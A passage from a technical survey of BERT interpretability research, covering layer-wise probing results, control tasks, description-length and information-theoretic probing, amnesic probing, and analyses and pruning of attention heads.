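Single sentences don't always follow that order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", "toronto" is a sports team. The probes' label for it changes from a place to an organisation between layers 3 and 7, but they already label it as the thing that was "smoked" by layer 2 or 3, so the semantic role came before the entity type. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first label "today" as a common noun and a date. Around layers 3 to 5 the labels change to proper noun and organisation, and from layer 6 the probes begin to label it as the one doing the blacking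 out.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same pipeline, on average, in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, though the order looked less neat after a closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging. The most informative layers were consistently lower in the multilingual model.

### Which layers are best for what?

Researchers broadly agree that syntax is easiest to read in the middle layers. The structural probe did best at layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and around layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large. Liu and colleagues found that layers 8 and 16 were best for labelling the links in a dependency tree.

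They also found that part-of-speech tagging worked best at layer 6 of BERT-base, and chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases, at layer 7. This need not contradict the claim that BERT processes parts of speech near the bottom, because a task's best layer and its expected layer measure different things, as in the three-layer example above. The last column of this table gives a similar average of Liu and colleagues' scores for BERT-base, counting only how much each layer improves on the best layer below it.

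| Task | Score on initial vectors | Best score | Best layer | Average layer of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.0 | 97.0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Chunking | 69.9 | 92.6 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Labelling dependency links | 83.5 | 95.9 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Named entities | 53.5 | 82.7 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Coreference | 74.9 | 76.9 | 11 | 4.7 |

These averages are not directly comparable with Tenney and colleagues' figures, because Tenney and colleagues' classifiers could combine several layers. But they show how both papers can be right about parts of speech. More than half of the improvement comes from layer 1, and accuracy varies by less than one percentage point from layer 3 to layer 12, so it makes little sense to say that the information is "in" layer 6.

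The five tasks also come in the same order in the last two columns, and that order is nearly the same as the classical pipeline's. The evidence for coreference is weak, though, because BERT-base improves on its initial vectors by only two points. BERT-large improves by seven points, with its best result at layer 21 of 24.

The results fit less well with the idea that syntax comes first and meaning later. Semantic tagging, which labels each word by its meaning in context, was easiest at layer 6 of BERT-base, as was part-of-speech tagging. Labelling semantic relations between words was easiest at layer 8, as was labelling grammatical ones. The amount of context a task requires may matter more than whether linguists call it syntax or semantics, a possibility that *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) later examined. Liu and colleagues doubted that upper layers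 specialise in meaning at all. They thought it more likely that these layers contain some semantic information because it happens to help with the pretraining task.

Jawahar and colleagues come down more firmly on the side of a hierarchy, with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They ran ten tasks on each layer of BERT-base:

| Task | Their category | Best layer |
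|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 |
| Which words the sentence contains | surface | 4 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 6 |
| Main constituents of the sentence | syntactic | 7 |
| Detecting swapped neighbouring words | syntactic | 9 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 7 |
| Tense of the main verb | semantic | 9 |
| Detecting swapped clauses | semantic | 9 |
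| Detecting a replaced noun or verb | semantic | 12 |

The surface tasks do peak early, but the best layers for the syntactic and semantic tasks overlap almost completely. Only one of the five semantic tasks scores best at the top layer. Classifying the subject's number as "semantic" is also odd, since Linzen and colleagues had used subject-verb agreement as a test of syntax. For tense, every layer from 5 to 12 scores between 89.5% and 90%, so it matters little which of them is best.

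All ten probes use the hidden state at CLS, which isn't a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning. Jawahar and colleagues did check their results against a BERT with random weights, which beat the trained model by 21 points on sentence length at layer 12. They suggest that training makes BERT store more complex information at the expense of simple features like sentence length.

The choice of method can reverse a result. In another experiment, Jawahar and colleagues grouped phrases from the chunking dataset that Liu and colleagues also used by the similarity of their hidden states, without training a classifier. The groups matched the real phrase types best at layer 1, with a score of 0.38 out of 1, and only half as well at layer 12. A trained probe on the same dataset kept improving until layer 7. Grouping depends on the largest differences between vectors, while a trained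 probe can pick out a small one. Phrase type probably becomes less prominent in the hidden state as other information builds up, even while it becomes easier for a classifier to extract.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar problem on GPT-2. Its new method, which uses prompts for probing, gave an entirely different order of tasks from the usual classifiers, with parts of speech above semantic roles and coreference. The source of the labels also complicates probing, because linguists have competing theories of semantic roles, for example. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) used the layer weights from edge probing to study how the choice of theory affects the results.

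### Word senses, entities and numbers

BERT is good at distinguishing the senses of a word. Liu and colleagues tested this with prepositions. In "booked for 2 nights at this hotel", "for" introduces a duration and "at" a location, but both words have other uses. A linear probe on layer 8 of BERT-base chose the right sense 88% of the time, compared with 52% for GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. The best earlier system built for the task reached 78%. *A Primer in BERTology* also describes studies in which the hidden states of an ambiguous word formed a separate cluster for each sense.

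BERT did worse on tasks involving entities. The best BERT-base layer scored 82.7 on recognising names, well below the 91.4 that a specialised system had reached without pretraining. On a coreference test where guessing scores 50, BERT-base scored 76.9 and GloVe scored 73.0. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models they studied captured little reusable information about entities and coreference.

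However, a low score could mean either that the information is missing from the hidden state or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations on ELMo by comparing the linear probe with two stronger ones. One added a non-linear layer but still used only a single word. The other had about as many parameters as the first and could also use the preceding words in the sentence.

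On finding grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.4, a stronger probe scored 47.5, and one with access to other words scored 48.9. Since access to other words made so little difference, the linear probe had probably just been too weak. That access helped more when the probe had to name the phrase three levels above a word in the syntax tree. The scores on that task were 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0, which suggests that the word's own hidden state lacked part of the information. The study didn't repeat this comparison on BERT, so it is unclear which explanation applies to BERT's low scores. One of the lowest was for finding the items joined by a word like "and", where the best layer of BERT-base reached only 43.9.

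Numbers are another weak point. According to *A Primer in BERTology*, Wallace and colleagues tried to recover numerical values and sums from BERT's hidden states, but their probes did badly on decimals and did not generalise beyond the numbers in the training data. This is partly because BERT's vocabulary can split two numbers of similar size into quite different pieces, so their initial vectors barely reflect how close the numbers are.

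A probe can fail even when the model has the information. Jawahar and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a masked verb should be singular or plural. With no attractor between subject and verb, the probe on the best layer scored 95.7, but with four attractors no layer's probe reached 50. Yet in Goldberg's test, BERT-base almost always picked the right verb in four-attractor sentences from the same collection. The tests differ, but the gap is too large for BERT to have lacked the information. Most sentences in that collection have no attractors, so the probes may have learned a shortcut that works only in easy cases.

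## Does a successful probe show that the model uses what it finds?

A high probe score can be as misleading as a low one. The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples and relied little on BERT's hidden states, or the states may contain the information but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Researchers have developed different tests for these two problems.

### Control tasks

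If a probe can tell from a hidden state that the word is "keys", it can get the part of speech right by memorising that "keys" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way:

1. Assign one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary at random. "Keys" might become a preposition.
2. Relabel the corpus so that each word has its arbitrary tag everywhere, in the training and test sentences alike.
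3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the arbitrary tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The arbitrary tags have no connection with grammar, so the hidden states can help only by revealing which word they belong to. The probe has to memorise the rest, word by word. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, with a linear probe and two probes that have an extra layer of neurons:

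| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 extra neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 extra neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary ones. The extra neurons mostly help it memorise, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. A probe with ten neurons does almost as well on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

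Selectivity can also change a comparison between models. With the 1,000-neuron probe, scores on the real tags showed no benefit from ELMo's training, with 97.0 for ELMo's second layer and 97.1 for an untrained recurrent layer. But selectivity was 8.8 for ELMo and only 1.6 for the untrained layer, where the probe could rely more on recognising words.

The simplest probe isn't always the best choice, though. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a simple probe scored 89.0 and a larger one 92.3. The larger probe scored even higher, 93.0, on a control version with arbitrary links, but Hewitt and Liang accept that a simple probe may be unable to find some information about syntax. The objection to larger probes affects Liu and colleagues' results for BERT, which come from linear probes, less than the pipeline claim, which relied on classifiers with a hidden layer.

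In *Probing via Prompting*, a prompt-based probe of GPT-2 scored 74.5% on arbitrary tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper conflicted with this result. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on arbitrary tags comes only from the probe, since the hidden states also contribute by identifying the word.

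Control tasks also have a limited range. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of these debates, Belinkov (2021) points out that these tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces a probe's accuracy with a measure that also reflects how hard that accuracy is to reach. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a text, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags. The measure is the number of bits she needs to send him the tags.

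If Bob knows only that there are 45 possible tags, Alice needs $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits, to send him each tag. If they share a probe that gives the right tag a probability of 0.97, she needs only $-\log_2 0.97$, or about 0.04 bits, to send that tag. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to get him one.

One way to include it is to send the tags in blocks. Alice sends the first block, 0.1% of the data, at the full price. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total is

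$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(z_j \mid h_j)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible tags, $n_1$ is the number of words in the first block, and $B$ is the number of blocks. Word $j$ has the hidden state $h_j$ and the tag $z_j$, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probability the probe assigns to that tag after training on every block before block $b$. The total is small when a probe becomes accurate after training on little data. Arbitrary tags make the total large, because one word's tag doesn't help predict another's.

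Voita and Titov also used a second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's parameters. The two methods agreed closely. These are the second method's results for a large probe on ELMo, in thousands of bits:

| Hidden states | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, arbitrary tags | Length, real tags | Length, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
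| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the initial vectors, this probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but its description length showed that the real tags were easier to learn. Across ten probe designs, comparing accuracy gave the wrong result for eight, while comparing description length gave the right result for all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random numbers used to start training, but layer 1 always ranked first by description length.

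Selectivity was higher for layer 2, and the table suggests why the two measures disagree. Words are harder to identify from layer 2, so the arbitrary tags are harder to learn there. This raises selectivity, but it doesn't make the real tags any easier to learn.

### Does BERT contain more information than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which a hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

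$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, before $R$ is known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A real probe can only underestimate the reduction, $H(T) - H(T \mid R)$, so on this definition researchers should always choose the probe that predicts best, however large it is.

Their argument then takes a surprising turn. Processing data can never add information about a label. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$, so the states can't contain more information about syntax than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same states, one could in principle also compute the sentence back from them:

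$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them must be equal, which means that BERT's states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence. We would therefore learn nothing about BERT from a perfect probe, only something about English.

The proof is sound, but it would work equally well for a BERT with random weights, as long as the model gave every sentence a different representation. In the same sense, an encrypted letter contains as much information as the original. Researchers usually want to know whether BERT has made the information easy to use. Ease of use also matters inside the network, because each later layer can do only a limited amount of computation.

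Pimentel and colleagues accept this reply and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously. Their own experiments show why this is needed. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. In six of them, BERT appeared to contain less information about parts of speech than fastText, which is impossible under their theory. The probes had too little training data to extract all the information in BERT's representations.

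In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. FastText, which represents words without context, reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT reduced it to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. For grammatical relations the gain was 12.2%, the highest in any of the eleven languages. There, BERT's use of context removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText had left (0.55 of 1.00 bit), although Pimentel and colleagues present these gains as modest.

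The practical disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own baseline, which compares a hidden state with a version that has the context removed. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found this baseline almost equivalent to control tasks, in theory and in experiments.

### Removing a property

A successful probe cannot establish that a model uses the property it finds. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on datasets in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property; for example, every sentence might be in the past tense. Knowing the property could not help with the training task, yet probes could still predict it from the models' hidden states.

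Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting a property from BERT's hidden states. They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property. For a property with two values, the classifier relies on a single direction $w$, and the deletion is a projection:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

If $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, removing the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ leaves $(1, -1)$. The dot product of this vector with $w$ is zero, so the classifier with weights $w$ no longer gets any information from it. A new classifier may still find the property in another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained one classifier after another, deleting the directions each one used, until a new classifier was at most one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states to BERT's output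 head and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

Deleting anything from a hidden state might do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. If the random deletion does as much harm, there is no evidence that BERT uses the property. In the first experiment BERT could see the words it had to predict, and it got 94% of them right before any deletion. The last three columns give percentages:

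| Property | Directions deleted (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
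| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but deleting this information did no harm. BERT may still use it in an earlier layer. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt much more than deleting random directions, so that information did matter.

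Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the loss in word prediction. Six cases are too few to establish much, and the loss was always larger when more directions were deleted, with the number deleted ranging from 738 down to 22. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance.

In a repeat of the experiment with the words masked, which is closer to how BERT was trained, BERT got 57% of the words right. Deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced this to 33%, compared with 55% for random deletion. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT now predicted "rotate" instead of "and". For grammatical relations, targeted and random deletion both reduced accuracy to 4.7%, so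 in the masked setting this comparison gives no evidence that BERT uses them.

Earlier work by Giulianelli and colleagues was more encouraging about probes. They improved a recurrent model's subject-verb agreement by using a probe to adjust its hidden states, and concluded that probes can identify information a model uses. The two results are compatible, because a model may use only some of the information that probes find.

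### How precise is the deletion?

A classifier trained to predict one property can also pick up properties correlated with it. For example, grammatical role is correlated with a word's position in the sentence, so deleting the role may also delete some information about position. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) includes a formal proof that removing a property by repeated projection can fail.

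Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. In a further control, they gave BERT back the correct labels and retrained its final step. Word prediction recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. To remove grammatical relations, they had deleted 738 of 768 directions, which evidently removed much else as well.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original method with two newer ones. Mean projection deletes the directions that separate the average hidden states of different labels. LEACE makes the smallest change that stops any linear classifier from predicting the labels. In two of three cases, random deletion did more harm than the original method, which by Elazar and colleagues' rule would mean there is no evidence that the model uses the information.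 Random deletion never did more harm than the newer methods, and models altered by those methods also recovered better when given the correct labels.

Both newer methods still remove only what a linear classifier can find. More powerful methods exist, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they may do more collateral damage, which makes a change in the model's behaviour harder to interpret. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines the two requirements in one score:

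$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

$C$ measures how completely an intervention changes the target property, and $S$ measures how well it leaves other properties alone. $S$ is also called selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity measured with control tasks. An intervention that does nothing has a perfect $S$ but a $C$ of zero, so its score is zero. If $C = 0.9$ and $S = 0.3$, the score is 0.45.

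### The pipeline claim again

Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties from BERT's intermediate layers and let the remaining layers run as usual. Tenney and colleagues had located part-of-speech information in the network's early layers. When the input words were not masked, however, deleting this information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 41 points. Deleting named-entity information also did the most harm at that layer, lowering accuracy by 31 points.

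The late peak may partly reflect how many layers remain after the deletion to restore the lost information. After a deletion in one of the first seven layers, a probe on the later layers could recover parts of speech with a loss of only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points after a deletion in a higher layer. The results also don't directly contradict each other, because Elazar and colleagues used BERT-base while Tenney and colleagues used BERT-large.

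When the words were masked, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract them accurately only in the upper layers. A property can therefore matter for the prediction in a layer far from the one where probes read it most easily.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the probing evidence, including Jawahar and colleagues' division of BERT into surface, syntactic and semantic layers, and concluded that it does not firmly support such a separation. Their own probe, GridLoc, takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. Using it, they found stronger regularities than the supposed pipeline, and they doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

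Jawahar and colleagues' own figures had already cast doubt on the separation. The pipeline still fairly describes where probes improve on average, but it is poor evidence that BERT performs the steps in that order.

### Do the results hold on new data?

Recent studies of causal models often test probes on a different kind of text than their training text, with widely varying results. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to detect mistakes in plain sums. These probes were about 85% accurate on sums inside a longer chain of reasoning, almost as accurate as probes trained on such chains. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that a probe trained on one kind of grammatical error could detect other kinds, though less accurately.

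*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency lost accuracy on new collections of texts. The probes had apparently relied on clues such as the texts' language and topic.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a probe on Mistral-7B, an open causal language model, predicted perfectly whether a question described a direct causal link. When the probe's training data left out two related families of questions, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, though the model still answered every question correctly. An accuracy of 8% is much worse than guessing between two options, so the probe must have learned a pattern that usually gave the wrong label on the new questions. A test on familiar questions would not have exposed this.

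Interventions don't remove this problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a chatbot's refusals as an example. A probe can show that refusal is predictable from a layer, and changing the hidden states can show that the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Amnesic probing has the same limit, since its results describe BERT's predictions on particular collections of text.

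### Current practice

Belinkov's review recommends choosing safeguards to suit the study. It suggests control tasks for properties of words and control datasets for properties of sentences. It also recommends measuring the probe's complexity to learn how easy a property is to extract, and using an intervention to learn whether the model uses that property.

Control tasks have become a standard baseline. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang's original design for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the answer to the worry that a high score reflects only the probe's capacity. No single method for removing information from a model's representations is as standard, but researchers widely accept that a claim that the model uses that information needs an intervention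 to support it.

Researchers have also adapted the controls to new shortcuts that probes could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer correctly when copied into another run. Earlier states in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

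*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe to study prompts that derail a 70-billion-parameter model. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87 and beat all 200 versions trained on shuffled labels. But a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the derailed responses still reached 0.72, because the derailing prompts were more ambiguous to begin with. Only the remaining gap of about 14 points could reflect something specific to the larger model. The study then used an intervention to test whether the information the probe found affected the larger model's responses.

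## What do attention heads do in each kind of model?

Researchers can see which words each attention head connects by looking at the attention weights, which the model computes as it processes text. This requires no extra training, unlike a probe, which needs many controls because it learns its task from labelled examples. In 2019 several groups tried this on BERT.

Each head multiplies the hidden state at every position by two fixed matrices, which gives a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$. The weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$ is

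$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query, which is 64 in both BERT-base and GPT-2 small. The sum runs over every position that $i$ can attend to. If the scores inside the exponentials are 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If all three scores are −10, each weight is still one third, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. A head therefore cannot give every token a low weight.

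An attention weight is the fraction by which a head multiplies one position's vector before summing. A large weight on a very short vector therefore adds little to the sum. The weight also doesn't show whether later layers use the result. After the first layer, the hidden state at "cabinet" contains information from other words, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to the word "cabinet".

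### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined all 144 heads of BERT-base in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). Some heads attend to tokens based only on their position. Four put an average of more than half their attention on the previous token, and five do the same with the next token.

To look for grammar, they treated each head as a ready-made classifier. For every word, the head's answer was whichever other word received the most weight. They compared these answers with hand-annotated newspaper text and tested each relation in both directions. Many related words are neighbours, so they also scored the best fixed rule for each relation, such as always choosing the next word. These are some of the results, where 8-11 means head 11 in layer 8:

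| Attention from → to | Best head | Accuracy | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") → its noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object → its verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary ("was") → main verb | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive ("her") → its noun | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition → its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun used as a modifier → its noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
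| Subject → its verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Head 4-10 finds the noun that another noun modifies 70% of the time, but a rule that always picks the next word is right just as often. The direct-object head is much more impressive because it beats its baseline rule by 47 points.

The result for subjects is surprisingly weak, given that BERT almost always gets subject-verb agreement right. It fits Lasri and colleagues' finding that much of the information about the subject reaches the verb through other words.

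Head 5-4 links expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention, 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word, and 69% for a small rule-based system. Liu and colleagues' probes had found little about coreference in BERT-base, so those probes may have underestimated the model.

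Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation could produce good scores by luck. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* by repeating the test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and on a copy with random weights. The best head for direct objects scored 86.4% in the trained model and 12.9% in the random one, so luck explains very little. RoBERTa, which usually outperforms BERT, reached only 69.3%, so a close match between heads and grammatical relations is not a reliable sign of a better model.

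Htut and colleagues also tried to extract whole parse trees. For each head, a program found the tree with the largest total attention weight along its links. No head did substantially better than a chain linking each word to the next, even though the program was given the correct root of every tree.

Syntactic information seems to be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that combined the attention weights of all 144 heads to predict which word each word depends on, and it was right 61% of the time. Adding GloVe word vectors, which let the classifier rely on different heads for different words, raised this to 77%. The same classifier scored only 30% on a BERT whose layers had random weights, and a classifier that used GloVe and word distances instead of attention scored 58%.

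Most heads have no obvious grammatical role. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva and colleagues sorted about 400 attention maps from fine-tuned BERT models by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest. Many maps showed only attention to CLS and SEP, to neighbouring tokens, or to both. Kovaleva and colleagues thought irregular maps were the most likely to reflect linguistic features, and these made up 32% to 61% of the maps, depending on the task. These figures are upper limits on the share of maps that reflect linguistic features, since an irregular map may not reflect any.

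### How many heads can a model lose?

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from a translation model and from a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed individually, and in four of those cases the translations improved. In BERT, they could reduce any one layer to its best single head and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

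Next they removed heads from the whole network, starting with those that had the lowest importance score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x} \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

$\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on example $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error. The score estimates how much the error would change if the head's output shrank towards zero.

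Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used a different method on the encoder of an English–Russian translation model. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates, so that the remaining heads could adapt. BLEU, in the last column, is a measure of translation quality on which their full models scored about 30:

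| Model | Method | Heads removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | from the finished model | 20% | not noticeable |
| BERT, whether one sentence follows from another | from the finished model | 40% | not noticeable |
| BERT, positive or negative reviews | from the finished model | up to 60% | not noticeable |
| Translation encoder, long sentences | during further training | 38 of 48 | 0.15 BLEU |
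| Translation encoder, film subtitles | during further training | 44 of 48 | 0.25 BLEU |

The different methods probably explain much of the gap in the numbers. Without retraining, performance fell sharply once Michel and colleagues pruned heads beyond these limits.

Before removing any heads, Voita and colleagues identified what the important ones did. Some attended to a neighbouring word, some followed a grammatical relation, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. These specialised heads were the last to be removed, and when 17 of the 48 heads were left, they still covered all of these functions.

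The same study allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of attention, because the encoder's self-attention is like BERT's and the decoder's self-attention covers only earlier words, like GPT-2's. When Voita and colleagues pruned the whole model on the long sentences, they could remove 34 of the 48 encoder heads and 17 of the 48 decoder self-attention heads without any loss. On subtitles, which average eight tokens per sentence, the decoder heads were only slightly harder to remove than the encoder heads.

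Kovaleva and colleagues found that two of BERT's 144 heads connected words in the same semantic frame, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". But disabling either head, by making it attend equally to every token, did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks they tested.

A head can look meaningful and still be removable for several reasons. The task may not need the relation that the head tracks. A classifier for film reviews, for example, can probably manage without knowing who was agitated. Another head may also do the same job, which would explain why Michel and colleagues could remove almost any head alone but not most of them together. Heads can also take over the functions of removed heads during further training. As Voita and colleagues pruned their model, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations as well.

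*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives theoretical support for the idea of spare heads. It analyses a simplified model in which the relevant information has a known number of features. The number of heads the model could lose without much harm was close to its total number of heads minus the number of features.

Kovaleva and colleagues improved some of their models by disabling heads. The largest gain, 3.2 percentage points, came from disabling the whole first layer on a task with about 2,700 examples. Some of that gain may be due to chance, since they tried every layer and the dataset was small.

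### Is attention an explanation?

Around the same time, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent classifiers with a single layer of attention in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). These classifiers labelled texts such as film reviews and medical records. People often explained such a classifier's decision by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights.

Jain and Wallace objected that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the prediction. They also found that they could replace a text's weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. They argued that if several sets of weights lead to the same prediction, none of them can be the reason for it.

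In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the first result convincing but not the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for each text separately, without changing the network that computes them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and therefore 179 weights, so it is not surprising that many combinations of weights give the same single output.

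Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a whole new network to copy the original's predictions while using weights as different as possible. On film reviews this succeeded, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 compared with the original's 0.902. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context:

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
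|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the copy | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a classifier that had no part in producing them, so they contain information about which words matter. The copy's weights were much less useful here, although on a third dataset, about anaemia, they worked as well as the original weights. On two datasets of news articles, the original network did almost as well with equal weights, so attention can't explain much about its decisions there.

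The two sides partly mean different things by "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention can give a plausible account of a decision, but they agree that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the only true account. Clark and colleagues avoid this issue because they want to know what BERT has learned, and a head that finds direct objects is evidence of that even if a particular prediction doesn't depend on it. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't support any claim about why BERT produced a given output.

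Attention can reveal little about individual outputs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies cases in which a language model uses a word it was told not to use. Where the pull towards the word was strong, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word and 1.2% when it avoided it.

### Large weights on short vectors

BERT attends most to SEP, the token that separates passages. In Clark and colleagues' 128-token texts, the two SEP tokens received more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would receive if attention were spread evenly.

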